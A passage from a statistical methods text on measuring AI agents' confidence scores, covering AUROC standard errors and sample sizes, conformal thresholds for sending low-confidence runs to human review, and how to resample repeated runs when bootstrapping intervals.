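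Reusing runs in this way is still worthwhile. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, studied readers who rated medical images for signs of disease. At an AUROC of about 0.9, a standard error of 0.03 requires 100 separate pairs of one diseased and one healthy case, or 200 images. Comparing every diseased case with every healthy one gives about the same precision with 109 images.

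### The variance formula and the rarer outcome

For a true AUROC of $\theta$, with $n_1$ successes and $n_0$ failures, Hanley and McNeil give the variance of the estimate as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_1n_0}.$$

The term $\theta(1-\theta)$ is the variance of a single pair. $Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen successes both outrank the same failure, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one success outranks two randomly chosen failures. If pairs that share a run were independent, both would equal $\theta^2$. $Q_1-\theta^2$ measures how much pairs with a common failure tend to agree, and $Q_2-\theta^2$ does the same for pairs with a common success.

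$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ depend on how the scores are distributed. For planning, Hanley and McNeil assume exponential distributions, which give $Q_1=\theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2=2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$. They found that normal or gamma distributions changed the standard error very little. At $\theta=0.70$, $Q_1-\theta^2$ is 0.0485 and $Q_2-\theta^2$ is 0.0865. With 50 successes and 50 failures, the numerator is $0.21+49\times0.0485+49\times0.0865=6.82$. Dividing by the 2,500 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.052, whereas treating the pairs as independent would give 0.009.

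| Successes | Failures | Standard error at AUROC 0.70 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.100 | ±0.20 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.074 | ±0.15 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.052 | ±0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.037 | ±0.07 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.068 | ±0.13 |
| 180 | 20 | 0.054 | ±0.11 |

The last three rows all use 200 runs, but the unbalanced ones are much less precise. Twenty successes and 180 failures give about the same precision as 30 of each. With only 20 successes, collecting more failures barely helps, because the standard error could not fall below 0.066 even with an unlimited number of them. The number of runs with the rarer outcome limits precision, so an agent that succeeds on a tenth of its tasks needs many runs before its AUROC is informative.

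The formula also gives different errors for 20 successes and for 20 failures, but the difference depends on the exponential assumption. If the scores of successes and failures followed two normal curves of equal spread, the error would be 0.061 in both cases. Before any data exist, it is safer to plan with the larger of the formula's two errors.

Showing that a score beats chance is a more modest goal. If the true AUROC is 0.70, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 30 successes and 30 failures for 80% power. If the true AUROC is 0.60, it needs about 130 of each. Stated confidence never reached an AUROC of 0.70 in Oh and colleagues' tests, so agent studies will often need more than 30 of each.

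### DeLong's method

Once the runs are in hand, the exponential assumption is unnecessary. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced a method that estimates the variance from the scores themselves. For each success, one computes the share of failures that it outranks. For each failure, one computes the share of successes that outrank it. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* uses the name "placements" for such values. Each set of placements averages to the AUROC, and the variance is

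$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_0^2}{n_0},$$

where $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the sample variances of the placements among successes and among failures.

In the ten-run example, the successes A, C, D, F and H have placements 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with variance 0.052. The failures B, E, G, I and J have placements 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1, with variance 0.112. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.052/5+0.112/5}=0.18$. The failures contribute about twice as much to it as the successes, mostly because of run B. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives 0.17. As *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains, DeLong's method ignores a second-order term in the exact variance. That term has $n_1n_0$ in its denominator, so it quickly becomes negligible as the number of runs grows.

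The method extends to two confidence scores on the same runs, such as an agent's stated confidence and a score built from its token probabilities. Each run then has two placements, one per score. If a run that misleads one score usually misleads the other, the placements rise and fall together, and so do the two AUROCs. DeLong's method estimates this covariance from the placements and subtracts it:

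$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_1)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_2)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta_1,\hat\theta_2).$$

Dividing the difference between two AUROCs by its standard error gives a $z$-statistic. With 50 successes, 50 failures and both AUROCs at 0.70, the standard error of the difference is 0.074 if the two estimates are uncorrelated, 0.052 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.033 if it is 0.8.

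### How many runs it takes to tell two scores apart

For large balanced samples with $n$ runs per class, the variance at AUROC 0.70 is close to $(Q_1+Q_2-2\theta^2)/n=0.135/n$. Suppose both scores have roughly this variance and their estimates have correlation $\rho$. The difference then has variance $2(1-\rho)\times0.135/n$. For 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the true difference $\delta$ must be $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors, which gives

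$$n\approx\frac{2.80^2\times2(1-\rho)\times0.135}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{2.12\,(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}.$$

| True difference in AUROC | Runs per class, $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2,350 | 1,180 | 470 |
| 0.05 | 850 | 420 | 170 |
| 0.10 | 210 | 110 | 40 |

Telling an AUROC of 0.70 from one of 0.75 at a correlation of 0.5 therefore takes about 420 successes and 420 failures, or 840 runs. Allowing for the slightly smaller variance at 0.75 reduces each count to 400. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, the same comparison would take about 2,900 runs for an agent with a 10% success rate.

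Hanley and McNeil's table lists 652 cases per class for distinguishing an AUROC of 0.70 from one of 0.75, lower than the 850 here mainly because their test is one-sided. They assumed a separate set of cases for each curve and warned that their numbers don't suit two readings of the same cases. That assumption fits a comparison of two agents that each produced their own runs, so the variances add and each agent needs its own 850 runs per class. If both agents attempted the same tasks, their AUROC estimates are probably still somewhat correlated, but the standard paired test can't use that correlation because the two agents succeed and fail on different tasks.

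The $\rho$ in the formula is the correlation between two AUROC estimates, which is lower than the correlation between the scores. Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, found by simulation that score correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 became AUROC correlations of about 0.15, 0.42 and 0.71. A researcher who sees a score correlation of 0.8 and uses the last column would plan 170 runs per class to detect a difference of 0.05, when the right number is about 250. Assuming no correlation has the opposite effect and makes the planned sample larger than necessary. In one of Shu and Zou's examples, a comparison of two ways to diagnose poor blood supply to the heart, the required sample grew from 127 patients to 434 when they set the correlation to zero instead of 0.8.

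*Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) calculates sample sizes for a higher baseline AUROC of 0.80. With continuous scores correlated at 0.8, 80% power takes 909 cases per class to detect a difference of 0.02, 225 for 0.04, 100 for 0.06 and 36 for 0.10. If the correlation is 0.3, a difference of 0.10 takes 107 cases per class. Coarse scores need larger samples than continuous ones, with 76 cases per class instead of 36 for a difference of 0.10 at a correlation of 0.8. This matters for agents that state only a few confidence values. However, Emir and colleagues used a different variance method for each kind of score, which may explain some of the gap.

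### Intervals that hold up in small samples

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is least reliable when AUROC is high. The estimate can't exceed 1, so its distribution has a longer tail towards 0.5. The estimated standard error also tends to shrink as the estimate approaches 1, so a sample that overestimates AUROC gives an interval that is too narrow.

Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, tested confidence intervals for AUROC in simulations with 40, 100 and 200 cases. With 40 cases and a true AUROC of 0.9, three common intervals, including the plain one that a widely used statistics package reports, contained the true value only 88 to 90% of the time. Coverage reached about 95% only with 200 cases and an AUROC of 0.7.

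A logit transformation largely solves this. One computes the interval on the scale of $\log\frac{\hat\theta}{1-\hat\theta}$, where the standard error is $\text{SE}/[\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)]$, and converts the endpoints back. For the ten runs, the plain interval from DeLong's standard error is 0.37 to 1.07, and the logit interval is 0.31 to 0.94. For an estimate of 0.95 from 20 successes and 20 failures, the plain interval is 0.88 to 1.02 and the logit interval is 0.81 to 0.99. In Kottas and colleagues' simulations with balanced classes, the logit interval covered the true value 95 to 96% of the time. Shu and Zou combined it with DeLong's variance and got coverage close to 95% with as few as 63 cases. A similar transformation of the difference between two AUROCs worked with 56 cases.

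Rink and Brannath's *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) reports worse results for DeLong's method. With 100 or 150 evaluation cases, the method's lower bounds were above the true AUROC too often. The most likely reason is that Rink and Brannath used the untransformed version and looked only at the lower bound, where the skew does the most harm.

Even the logit interval fails when every success outranks every failure, because the estimated AUROC is then 1, its DeLong standard error is zero, and the logit is infinite. Kottas and colleagues' continuity-corrected interval can still be computed, but with 40 cases it runs from 0.9875 to 1, which is far too narrow.

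Their simpler interval is more useful for reading other people's results, because it needs only the AUROC and the total number of runs $n$:

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{0.75\,n-1}}.$$

For an AUROC of 0.70 from 50 runs, this implies a standard error of 0.076, close to the table's 0.074 for 25 runs of each outcome. But it assumes balanced outcomes. When one class outnumbered the other nine to one, the median coverage of its interval fell to 76%, while the logit interval was only slightly too narrow.

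Lenders face this kind of imbalance when they test credit scores on portfolios with few defaults. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, simulated between 5 and 50 defaulters against 250 borrowers who repaid, with a true AUROC of about 0.72. With continuous scores, coverage was poor for 15 defaulters or fewer, and with 20 or fewer the intervals often included 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing. Below 20, bootstrap intervals did worse than intervals based on a normal approximation. Tasche repeated each setting only 100 times, so these cut-offs are approximate, but 20 cases of the rarer outcome is a sensible minimum for reporting an interval.

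None of these methods accounts for repeated runs of the same task. In simulations of repeated diagnostic measurements, *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC* found that intervals ignoring the repetition covered the true AUROC as little as 63% of the time when subjects differed strongly. Repeats also change what a pooled AUROC measures, since a confidence score can get a high AUROC just by being higher on easy tasks.

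Shu and Zou point out that a sample size planned only around a confidence interval's average width gives about a 50% chance of reaching the desired lower limit, even if the interval is valid. They call this chance assurance and calculate the sample size needed to raise it. If the true AUROC is 0.90, an 80% chance of a lower limit above 0.85 requires 412 balanced cases.

### Choosing the best of many scores

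Researchers usually test several confidence scores, varying the prompt, the way token probabilities are combined and the kind of agreement measured between repeated runs, and then report the score with the highest AUROC. That AUROC is too high on average, because a score can rank first partly by chance on these particular runs.

Suppose $K$ scores all have the same true AUROC $\theta$, their estimates have standard error $\sigma$, and every two estimates have correlation $\rho$. Under a normal approximation, the expected AUROC of the winner is

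$$\theta+e_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $e_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal values, about 1.16 for five scores, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Take ten scores with a true AUROC of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.5. With 25 successes and 25 failures, the best of them will show about 0.78. With 100 of each it will still show 0.74. The best of twenty worthless scores, tested on 25 and 25, will show about 0.61.

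In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared 22 confidence scores for five models on four sets of 50 to 200 agent tasks. One model succeeded on 12 of the 50 airline tasks, and the best score for that model had an AUROC of 0.647. If all 22 scores were no better than chance and had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the best would still have an AUROC of about 0.63. Bouchard and Chauhan treat such rankings as descriptive and flag every set with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. They report that the best score's interval excluded chance in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task set, but they calculated those intervals as if they had chosen each best score in advance.

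Selection can also bias a comparison between families of scores. For the airline tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan compared the best of six scores based on agreement between runs with the best of two based on the model's judgement of its own work, using the same tasks to select the scores and compare them. If all eight scores were equally good, the larger family would still lead by about 0.04 on average with 37 successes and 13 failures, assuming a correlation of 0.5 throughout.

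Corrections for multiple comparisons control the false alarm rate but reduce power. The Šidák correction for $m$ tests replaces the significance level $\alpha$ with $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}$. For ten tests at an overall 5%, the level for each test is 0.5%, and the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.80. The 420 runs per class that gave 80% power for a difference of 0.05 now give 50%, and restoring 80% takes about 710. Comparing every pair of ten scores takes 45 tests, and the same 420 runs per class give each test a power of about one third. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves* describes a single test of whether all the scores have equal AUROCs as the step before any pairwise comparison. This test can show that the AUROCs differ but not which score is better.

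The Šidák correction is stricter than necessary when the scores are positively correlated, as confidence scores on the same runs usually are. Rink and Brannath account for this correlation. They redraw the evaluation cases many times, and for each redraw they compute every model's performance, put the results on a common scale, and record the largest. The distribution of these maxima shows how much chance alone can raise the measured performance of the best model in this particular set. In their breast cancer diagnosis example with 175 evaluation cases, the lower bound on the best model's accuracy was 92.0% with this method and 90.7% with a bootstrap bound and the Šidák correction. A single model chosen before evaluation had an uncorrected bootstrap bound of 92.9%.

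Choosing a score on one half of the tasks and evaluating it on the other half also removes the bias. With 50 successes and 50 failures, the split raises the standard error of the final AUROC from 0.052 to 0.074. A researcher who names one main score before looking at any outcomes can use all 100 runs and needs no correction.

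## Conformal thresholds from small samples: theory and limits

An operator needs a cut-off to act on a confidence score, even one that ranks runs well. The method for setting it in the first section is called split conformal calibration. Suppose an agent's low-confidence runs go to a person, and the operator wants at most 10% of failed runs to go unchecked, so $\alpha=0.10$. The operator runs the agent on fresh tasks, lets every run finish whatever its confidence, and keeps the $n$ runs that failed. The cut-off is the $k$-th smallest of their confidences, with $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and later runs at or below it go to a person.

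With 19 failed runs, $k$ is 18, so the cut-off is the second-highest confidence among them. The next failed run brings the total to 20. If the 20 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new run is equally likely to take any place from lowest to highest confidence. It goes to a person if it is among the lowest 18, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, the probability is $k/(n+1)$. Angelopoulos and Bates show that the probability is never below $1-\alpha$ and, without ties, exceeds it by at most $1/(n+1)$.

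The procedure fails when $k$ is larger than $n$. With eight failed runs and $\alpha=0.10$, the formula asks for the ninth smallest of eight confidences. The cut-off is then infinite, and every run goes to a person. The condition $k\le n$ works out to

$$n\ \ge\ \frac1\alpha-1,$$

so an error rate of 10% takes at least 9 failed runs, 5% takes 19 and 1% takes 99. At these minimum sizes the cut-off is the highest confidence of any failed run, so a single very overconfident failure determines it.

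Ties make the rule more cautious than necessary. Suppose an agent never states a confidence above 0.95 and states 0.95 on a fifth of its failures. The cut-off will usually be 0.95, so every run goes to a person. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, notes that breaking ties at random restores the exact guarantee, but then a person may see one of two equally confident runs and not the other purely by chance.

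### The coverage of the one threshold in hand

A cut-off's coverage is the share of future failures it catches. The 90% guarantee applies to the average coverage over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator draws only one. The cut-off from that set has a fixed but unknown coverage, which may be above or below 90%.

For independent runs with continuous scores, coverage follows a Beta$(k,\,n+1-k)$ distribution, so how far off it may be depends only on $n$ and $k$, not on the distribution of the scores. Its mean is $k/(n+1)$ and its standard deviation is roughly $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. The table shows how coverage varies for a 90% target. The last column gives the coverage that 5% of calibration sets fall below.

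| Failed runs | $k$ | Standard deviation of coverage | 5th percentile of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 0.041 | 83% |
| 100 | 91 | 0.030 | 85% |
| 500 | 451 | 0.013 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.009 | 88% |

An operator who uses 50 failed runs to set a threshold that should let 10% of failures through has a one in twenty chance of letting through 17% or more. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) calculate in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that with 30 calibration examples, coverage falls below 85% about 15% of the time and below 80% about 4% of the time.

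Close to half of all thresholds fall short of the target, however large the calibration set. Zwart puts the share at 43% for 50 examples and 48% for 500. More data only makes the shortfall smaller. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) cites the common rule of thumb that 1,000 calibration examples often suffice, which fits the standard deviation of about one percentage point in the table. Collecting 1,000 failures from an agent that fails a fifth of the time takes about 5,000 runs.

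Measuring the coverage of a finished threshold requires additional failed runs. Fifty of them would estimate it to within about eight percentage points either way, which is no more precise than the range the Beta distribution already implies.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

A stronger guarantee limits how often the calibration set produces a bad threshold. The operator picks a minimum coverage, say 90%, and a confidence level, say 95%. At least 95% of possible calibration sets must then give a threshold with at least 90% coverage.

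The fewest runs that can achieve this follow from a short argument. The most cautious finite cut-off is the highest confidence among the $n$ failed runs. Its coverage is below 90% only if all $n$ confidences fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, which has probability $0.9^n$. This must be at most 0.05:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9}=28.4,$$

so 29 failed runs are the minimum. The same argument gives 59 for 95% coverage and 299 for 99%.

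A larger sample allows a less extreme cut-off. The operator can use the second-highest confidence with at least 46 failures and the third-highest with at least 61. With 100 failures, the operator can use the fifth-highest, whereas the ordinary procedure uses the tenth-highest. The fifth-highest gives an average coverage of 95%, five points above the minimum.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) is one of two recent papers that turn this calculation into a procedure. It deals with fast approximations of engineering simulations, where each data point can also be expensive. In its example with 100 calibration points and a 90% coverage target, about 10% of ordinary thresholds have coverage below 86%. Its method, which comes with software, searches for the smallest $k$ whose Beta distribution meets the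 chosen minimum coverage and confidence.

Zwart's Small-Sample Beta Correction does the same search and reports that a request is infeasible when even the most extreme cut-off cannot meet it. It also has a version for a limited number of future cases, where chance in those cases adds to the uncertainty. Zwart simulated this version with 100 calibration examples and a target of at least 90% coverage of the next 100 cases, with 90% confidence. Coverage fell below 90% in 41% of trials with the ordinary procedure and in 9.6% with the corrected one.

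General-purpose bounds need many more runs than the Beta calculation. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) quotes a bound of $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$ on the probability that the error rate exceeds $\alpha$ by more than $\gamma$, where $n$ is the number of runs. This bound cannot guarantee an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence from fewer than 150 runs, because $\gamma$ alone would exceed 10%. The exact Beta calculation needs 29 runs. In Zwart's simulation, a correction of this type missed the coverage target in only 0.04% of trials, when 10% was allowed.

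Catching more failures also means sending more successful runs to a person for review. Suppose the scores of successes and failures follow two normal curves of equal spread, with an AUROC of 0.70. A cut-off that catches 90% of failures accepts only 29% of successes. With 50 failures, the high-probability guarantee raises average coverage to 96%, and the share of successes accepted falls to about 15%. At an AUROC of 0.90, the same increase in coverage lowers that share from 70% to 52%. Small samples are therefore a bigger problem when the score is weak, because the cautious cut-off they require sends most successes to a person along with nearly all failures.

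Neither guarantee holds for each kind of task separately. A cut-off with 90% coverage overall might catch nearly all failed flight changes but only half of failed refunds. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) studies bounds on how much coverage varies between inputs. Setting a separate cut-off for each kind of task avoids the problem, but then each kind needs its own failed runs.

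### Only failures count towards the sample size

Only failed runs count toward a limit on the share of failures let through, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time needs about 250 runs to supply 50 failures. The table gives the expected number of runs for the minimum sample sizes above.

| Share of failures let through | Guarantee | Failures needed | Runs at 80% success | Runs at 95% success |
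|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | on average | 9 | 45 | 180 |
| 10% | with 95% confidence | 29 | 145 | 580 |
| 5% | on average | 19 | 95 | 380 |
| 5% | with 95% confidence | 59 | 295 | 1,180 |
| 1% | on average | 99 | 495 | 1,980 |
| 1% | with 95% confidence | 299 | 1,495 | 5,980 |

Because the number of failures varies by chance, 145 runs produce the required 29 failures only about half the time. A 95% chance takes about 190 runs. Certifying the threshold takes more runs for an agent that fails less often.

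Some methods seem to avoid this by using every run. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, limit the share of all runs that the system accepts and that turn out to be failures. They choose the most permissive threshold for which

$$\frac{1+\text{accepted failures}}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $n$ now counts all calibration runs. For 250 runs with 50 failures, a limit of 10% would allow 24 accepted failures, nearly half of them. To let through no more than a tenth of the failures, the limit has to be 2% of all runs, which allows four accepted failures. The ordinary procedure with 50 failures and $\alpha=0.10$ also leaves exactly four above the cut-off, so counting all runs saves nothing when the goal is the same.

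Calibrating on successes instead limits false alarms. The same 250 runs include 200 successes, which give the false alarm rate a standard deviation of 0.021 at a 10% target, half the figure for 50 failures. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) does this for language-model agents, flagging steps that look unusual compared with held-out successful runs. A threshold set this way does not guarantee how many failures it catches.

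*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of failure alarms for robots, tests each threshold against two targets, one for false alarms and one for detecting failures early. If no threshold passes both tests, the method sets none. It requires labelled examples of both successful and failed runs, but it shows when the sample is inadequate.

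Labelling errors also affect the cut-off more than they affect an average. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of successes and 5% of failures, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Then about 17% of the runs labelled as failures are actually successes. If the confidence score separates successes from failures well, these runs have high confidence and raise the cut-off, which is safe but sends more runs to people. Errors in the other direction are more dangerous, because a judge that approves convincing failures removes them from the calibration set and makes the cut-off too low. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026), a language model judge called once per answer approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers it saw.

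### Repeated tasks and dependent steps

Exchangeability fails if the calibration set has several runs of each task and the agent will later face new tasks. Ramos and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which repeats of a task have identical scores and coverage varies as much as it would with one failure per task. With five failures from each of ten tasks, the standard deviation of coverage is then 0.083, compared with 0.041 for fifty failures from different tasks, and the chance of coverage below 80% is 11% instead of 2%. The operator can restore exchangeability by picking one attempt per task at random, before looking at the outcomes, and calibrating on the picks that failed, but this discards most of the repeats.

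The steps within a run can depend on each other, provided that each run contributes a single score. Opoku and Banahene's guarantee requires exchangeability only between complete runs, so it still holds when an early mistake affects every later step. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses the same approach for robots, scoring each run by its highest smoothed anomaly score. An alarm can then check every step, because its threshold is based on the highest score in each run.

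Setting a threshold from individual steps is a mistake because false alarms accumulate over a run. If each step of a successful run has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a 50-step run has a 92% chance of at least one. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) describes the standard correction, which divides the total error rate by the number of steps. This works however the steps depend on each other, but it requires many more calibration runs. With ten steps and a total error rate of 10%, each step is allowed 1%, so its threshold needs at least 99 calibration runs, compared with 9 for a single score per run.

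Li tested this correction on a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack, using six open models and two datasets. With a 90% target, the prediction sets at both stages contained the true labels 92.7% of the time on average. Measuring joint failures directly gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the correction's when the sample was large enough, but a looser one when the sample was small.

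### A changed agent

A new model, prompt or tool breaks exchangeability between the old runs and the new ones, and collecting more runs from the old setup does not restore it. In one statistical model that Ramos and colleagues work through, coverage falls about three points below a 90% target when scores spread 10% wider after calibration. A shift in confidence can lower coverage more. If an update raises the confidence of failed runs by half a standard deviation and their scores follow a normal curve, coverage drops from 90% to 78%, and more than twice as many failures pass the threshold.

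Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a threshold still works. When Li applied classifiers calibrated on one dataset to traffic from the other, every prediction set in all twelve settings missed the true label, even where the classifier's first guess was right 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty, which an operator could notice without labels. For an agent, the equivalent sign would be a sudden change in the share of runs sent to a person, although that share might barely change if the agent became more confident on runs that fail.

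Calibration also can't make up for possibilities that the agent never considers. *SafeCommit* (2026) simulates agents that act from memory. Each agent lists possible states of the world and uses a conformal threshold to decide which to keep. With 2,000 calibration episodes per simulation and a target error rate of 5%, the actual rate was 2.6%. When the list left out the true state about 10% of the time, the error rate rose to 10.1%.

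Reweighting old runs by their similarity to current ones, as Opoku and Banahene propose, requires a large sample. For 50 candidate thresholds at 95% confidence, their allowance for sampling error alone exceeds their 8% target unless the old runs are equivalent to at least 540 independent ones. A fresh calibration set is safer. It needs to include runs that the current threshold rejected, because the failures among accepted runs all have high confidence.

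### Calibration sets in studies of agents

Most of these guarantees have been tested in settings where runs are cheap. Mouzouni's title refers to AI agents, but the experiments use models that answer in a single turn, with calibration sets of 82 to 500 questions. The method asks each question several times and ranks the answers by frequency. Its main result is an estimate of the share of questions whose most frequent answer is acceptable, corrected slightly downward. The estimate was still above the true value 40 to 47% of the time, so Mouzouni also reports 95% lower bounds, which are 1.5 to 8.5 points lower. At ten attempts per task, the number Mouzouni uses as an illustration, even the smallest calibration set would take 820 runs of a multi-step agent.

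Opoku and Banahene treat the whole run as the unit, but many of their tests use simulated or scripted agents. In one test, an agent has to find a passage that supports its answer, and the search becomes harder after calibration. With a target of 8%, a threshold based only on confidence in the final answer accepted failures in 31.7% of runs. A threshold based on the whole run reduced that share to nearly zero, but it also raised the share of runs that the system stopped or handed over from 45% to 68%. Many of those interventions were probably unnecessary, since the error rate was so far below the target.

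Studies of robots apply similar methods to physical tasks, sometimes with looser guarantees. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the finite-sample correction, so it calls its error level approximate. With 20 calibration runs and a 90% target, average coverage without the correction is 86%. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on tasks the robot has practised and applies the threshold to new tasks, where its false-alarm guarantee holds only approximately.

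## Bootstrap intervals: what to resample and what they miss

DeLong's formula gives the uncertainty of AUROC, and a normal approximation gives that of the signed gap, but ECE needs special treatment. The bootstrap seems to work for every metric. It treats the sample as the whole population, draws new samples from it, and measures how much the metric varies between them. It requires no new runs, but the analyst has to decide what to resample, and the wrong choice can make the interval several times too narrow.

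### Percentile, cluster and nested forms

The percentile bootstrap works as follows for $n$ runs, each of a different task.

1. Draw $n$ runs from the $n$ in hand, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute the metric on the redrawn set. The result is called a replicate.
3. Do this many times, for example 10,000.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the replicates as the ends of a 95% interval.

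The cluster bootstrap resamples tasks instead of runs. Each drawn task includes all its runs, and a task drawn twice counts twice. To compare two confidence scores, one computes both on each resampled set and takes the percentiles of their difference across sets.

The nested bootstrap applies when scores come from a calibrator fitted on the study's own runs. Different runs would have produced a different calibrator, so the analyst refits it on every redrawn set, repeating any choice of penalty, and then computes the metric on out-of-fold scores. All copies of a task have to go into the same fold. Holding the calibrator fixed gives an interval for how that calibrator will perform on new tasks, while the nested bootstrap gives one for the whole procedure of collecting $n$ runs and fitting a calibrator to them. Lin and colleagues used recorded agent runs to measure how much the refitting matters.

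### Five tasks, twenty runs, two hundred steps

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks four times each, takes ten steps per run, and states a confidence of 0.80 at every step. It succeeds on 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0 of its attempts at the five tasks, or 12 of 20 runs, so the signed gap between confidence and success rate is 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20. If we label every step with its run's outcome, the gap over all 200 steps is also +0.20. The bootstrap interval around this gap depends on what we resample.

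| What is redrawn | Number of units | 95% interval for the signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 200 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Runs, separately within each task | 20 | +0.10 to +0.30 |
| Runs, ignoring tasks | 20 | 0.00 to +0.40 |
| Tasks, with all their runs | 5 | −0.15 to +0.55 |

Only two of these intervals correspond to a sensible question. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the noise in an agent's execution from the differences between tasks. If the agent will only face these five tasks, only execution noise matters, so it is right to redraw runs within each task. Even then, the interval is somewhat narrow, because it treats the outcome as certain on the three tasks where all four outcomes were identical. If the claim is about new tasks, the tasks have to be redrawn too, and the data are then consistent with anything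 from moderate underconfidence to extreme overconfidence.

Redrawing steps overstates how much data there is because it treats ten copies of one label as ten observations. A bootstrap should imitate a new study, which would have different runs. When one redraws 200 steps, a given run has only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being left out, so practically every replicate contains the same 20 runs in slightly different proportions. When one redraws runs, each run is missing from 36% of replicates. The error also grows with the length of the log. If the agent took 1,000 steps per run instead of ten, the step-level interval would shrink to less than one percentage point either way, even though there would still be only 20 outcomes and five tasks.

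Even the task-level interval is too narrow here, because the percentile bootstrap does not account for the uncertainty in estimating the variation between tasks from only five of them. A $t$ interval on the five task means accounts for this and is 58% wider, from −0.36 to +0.76. Its lower end is impossible, since an agent that always states 0.80 cannot be underconfident by more than 0.20. With twenty tasks, the $t$ interval would be only about 10% wider than the bootstrap interval.

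For simple averages a formula can replace the bootstrap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add up each task's deviations before squaring them. Apart from a small correction, the formula is

$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{t}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in t}d_i\Bigr)^2},$$

where $d_i$ is a run's difference from the overall mean. In the example this gives 0.18, the same as the spread of the cluster bootstrap. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary unless the estimator or the sampling scheme is complicated.

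Pooling repeated runs is an easy mistake, and it can make an interval far too narrow. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times on each GAIA question. They warn against pooling the trials when estimating variances, but their formula for the standard error of accuracy divides by the total number of trials. GPT-4o with web search succeeded 6.6% of the time on the 26 hardest questions, and the formula gives that result a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points. Differences between questions made up 30% of the variance, and accounting for them raises the margin to about 5.4 points.

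### Hathidara's offline and online intervals

Hathidara's October 2026 study uses both step-level and task-level intervals. The model learns through reinforcement learning to state its confidence, and the reward is highest when that confidence matches the eventual outcome. In the offline experiments, the model learns from recordings of an untrained agent, one per game, and in the online experiments it learns from its own attempts, six per task.

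The offline intervals are based on resampled steps, which is why Hathidara warns that they "understate uncertainty". The training recordings contain about five steps per game in ALFWorld and about three in WebShop, a simulated online shop. If the test recordings are similar and confidence barely changes within a run, the intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide for ALFWorld and 1.7 times as wide for WebShop. Resampling whole recordings would have fixed this without any new runs.

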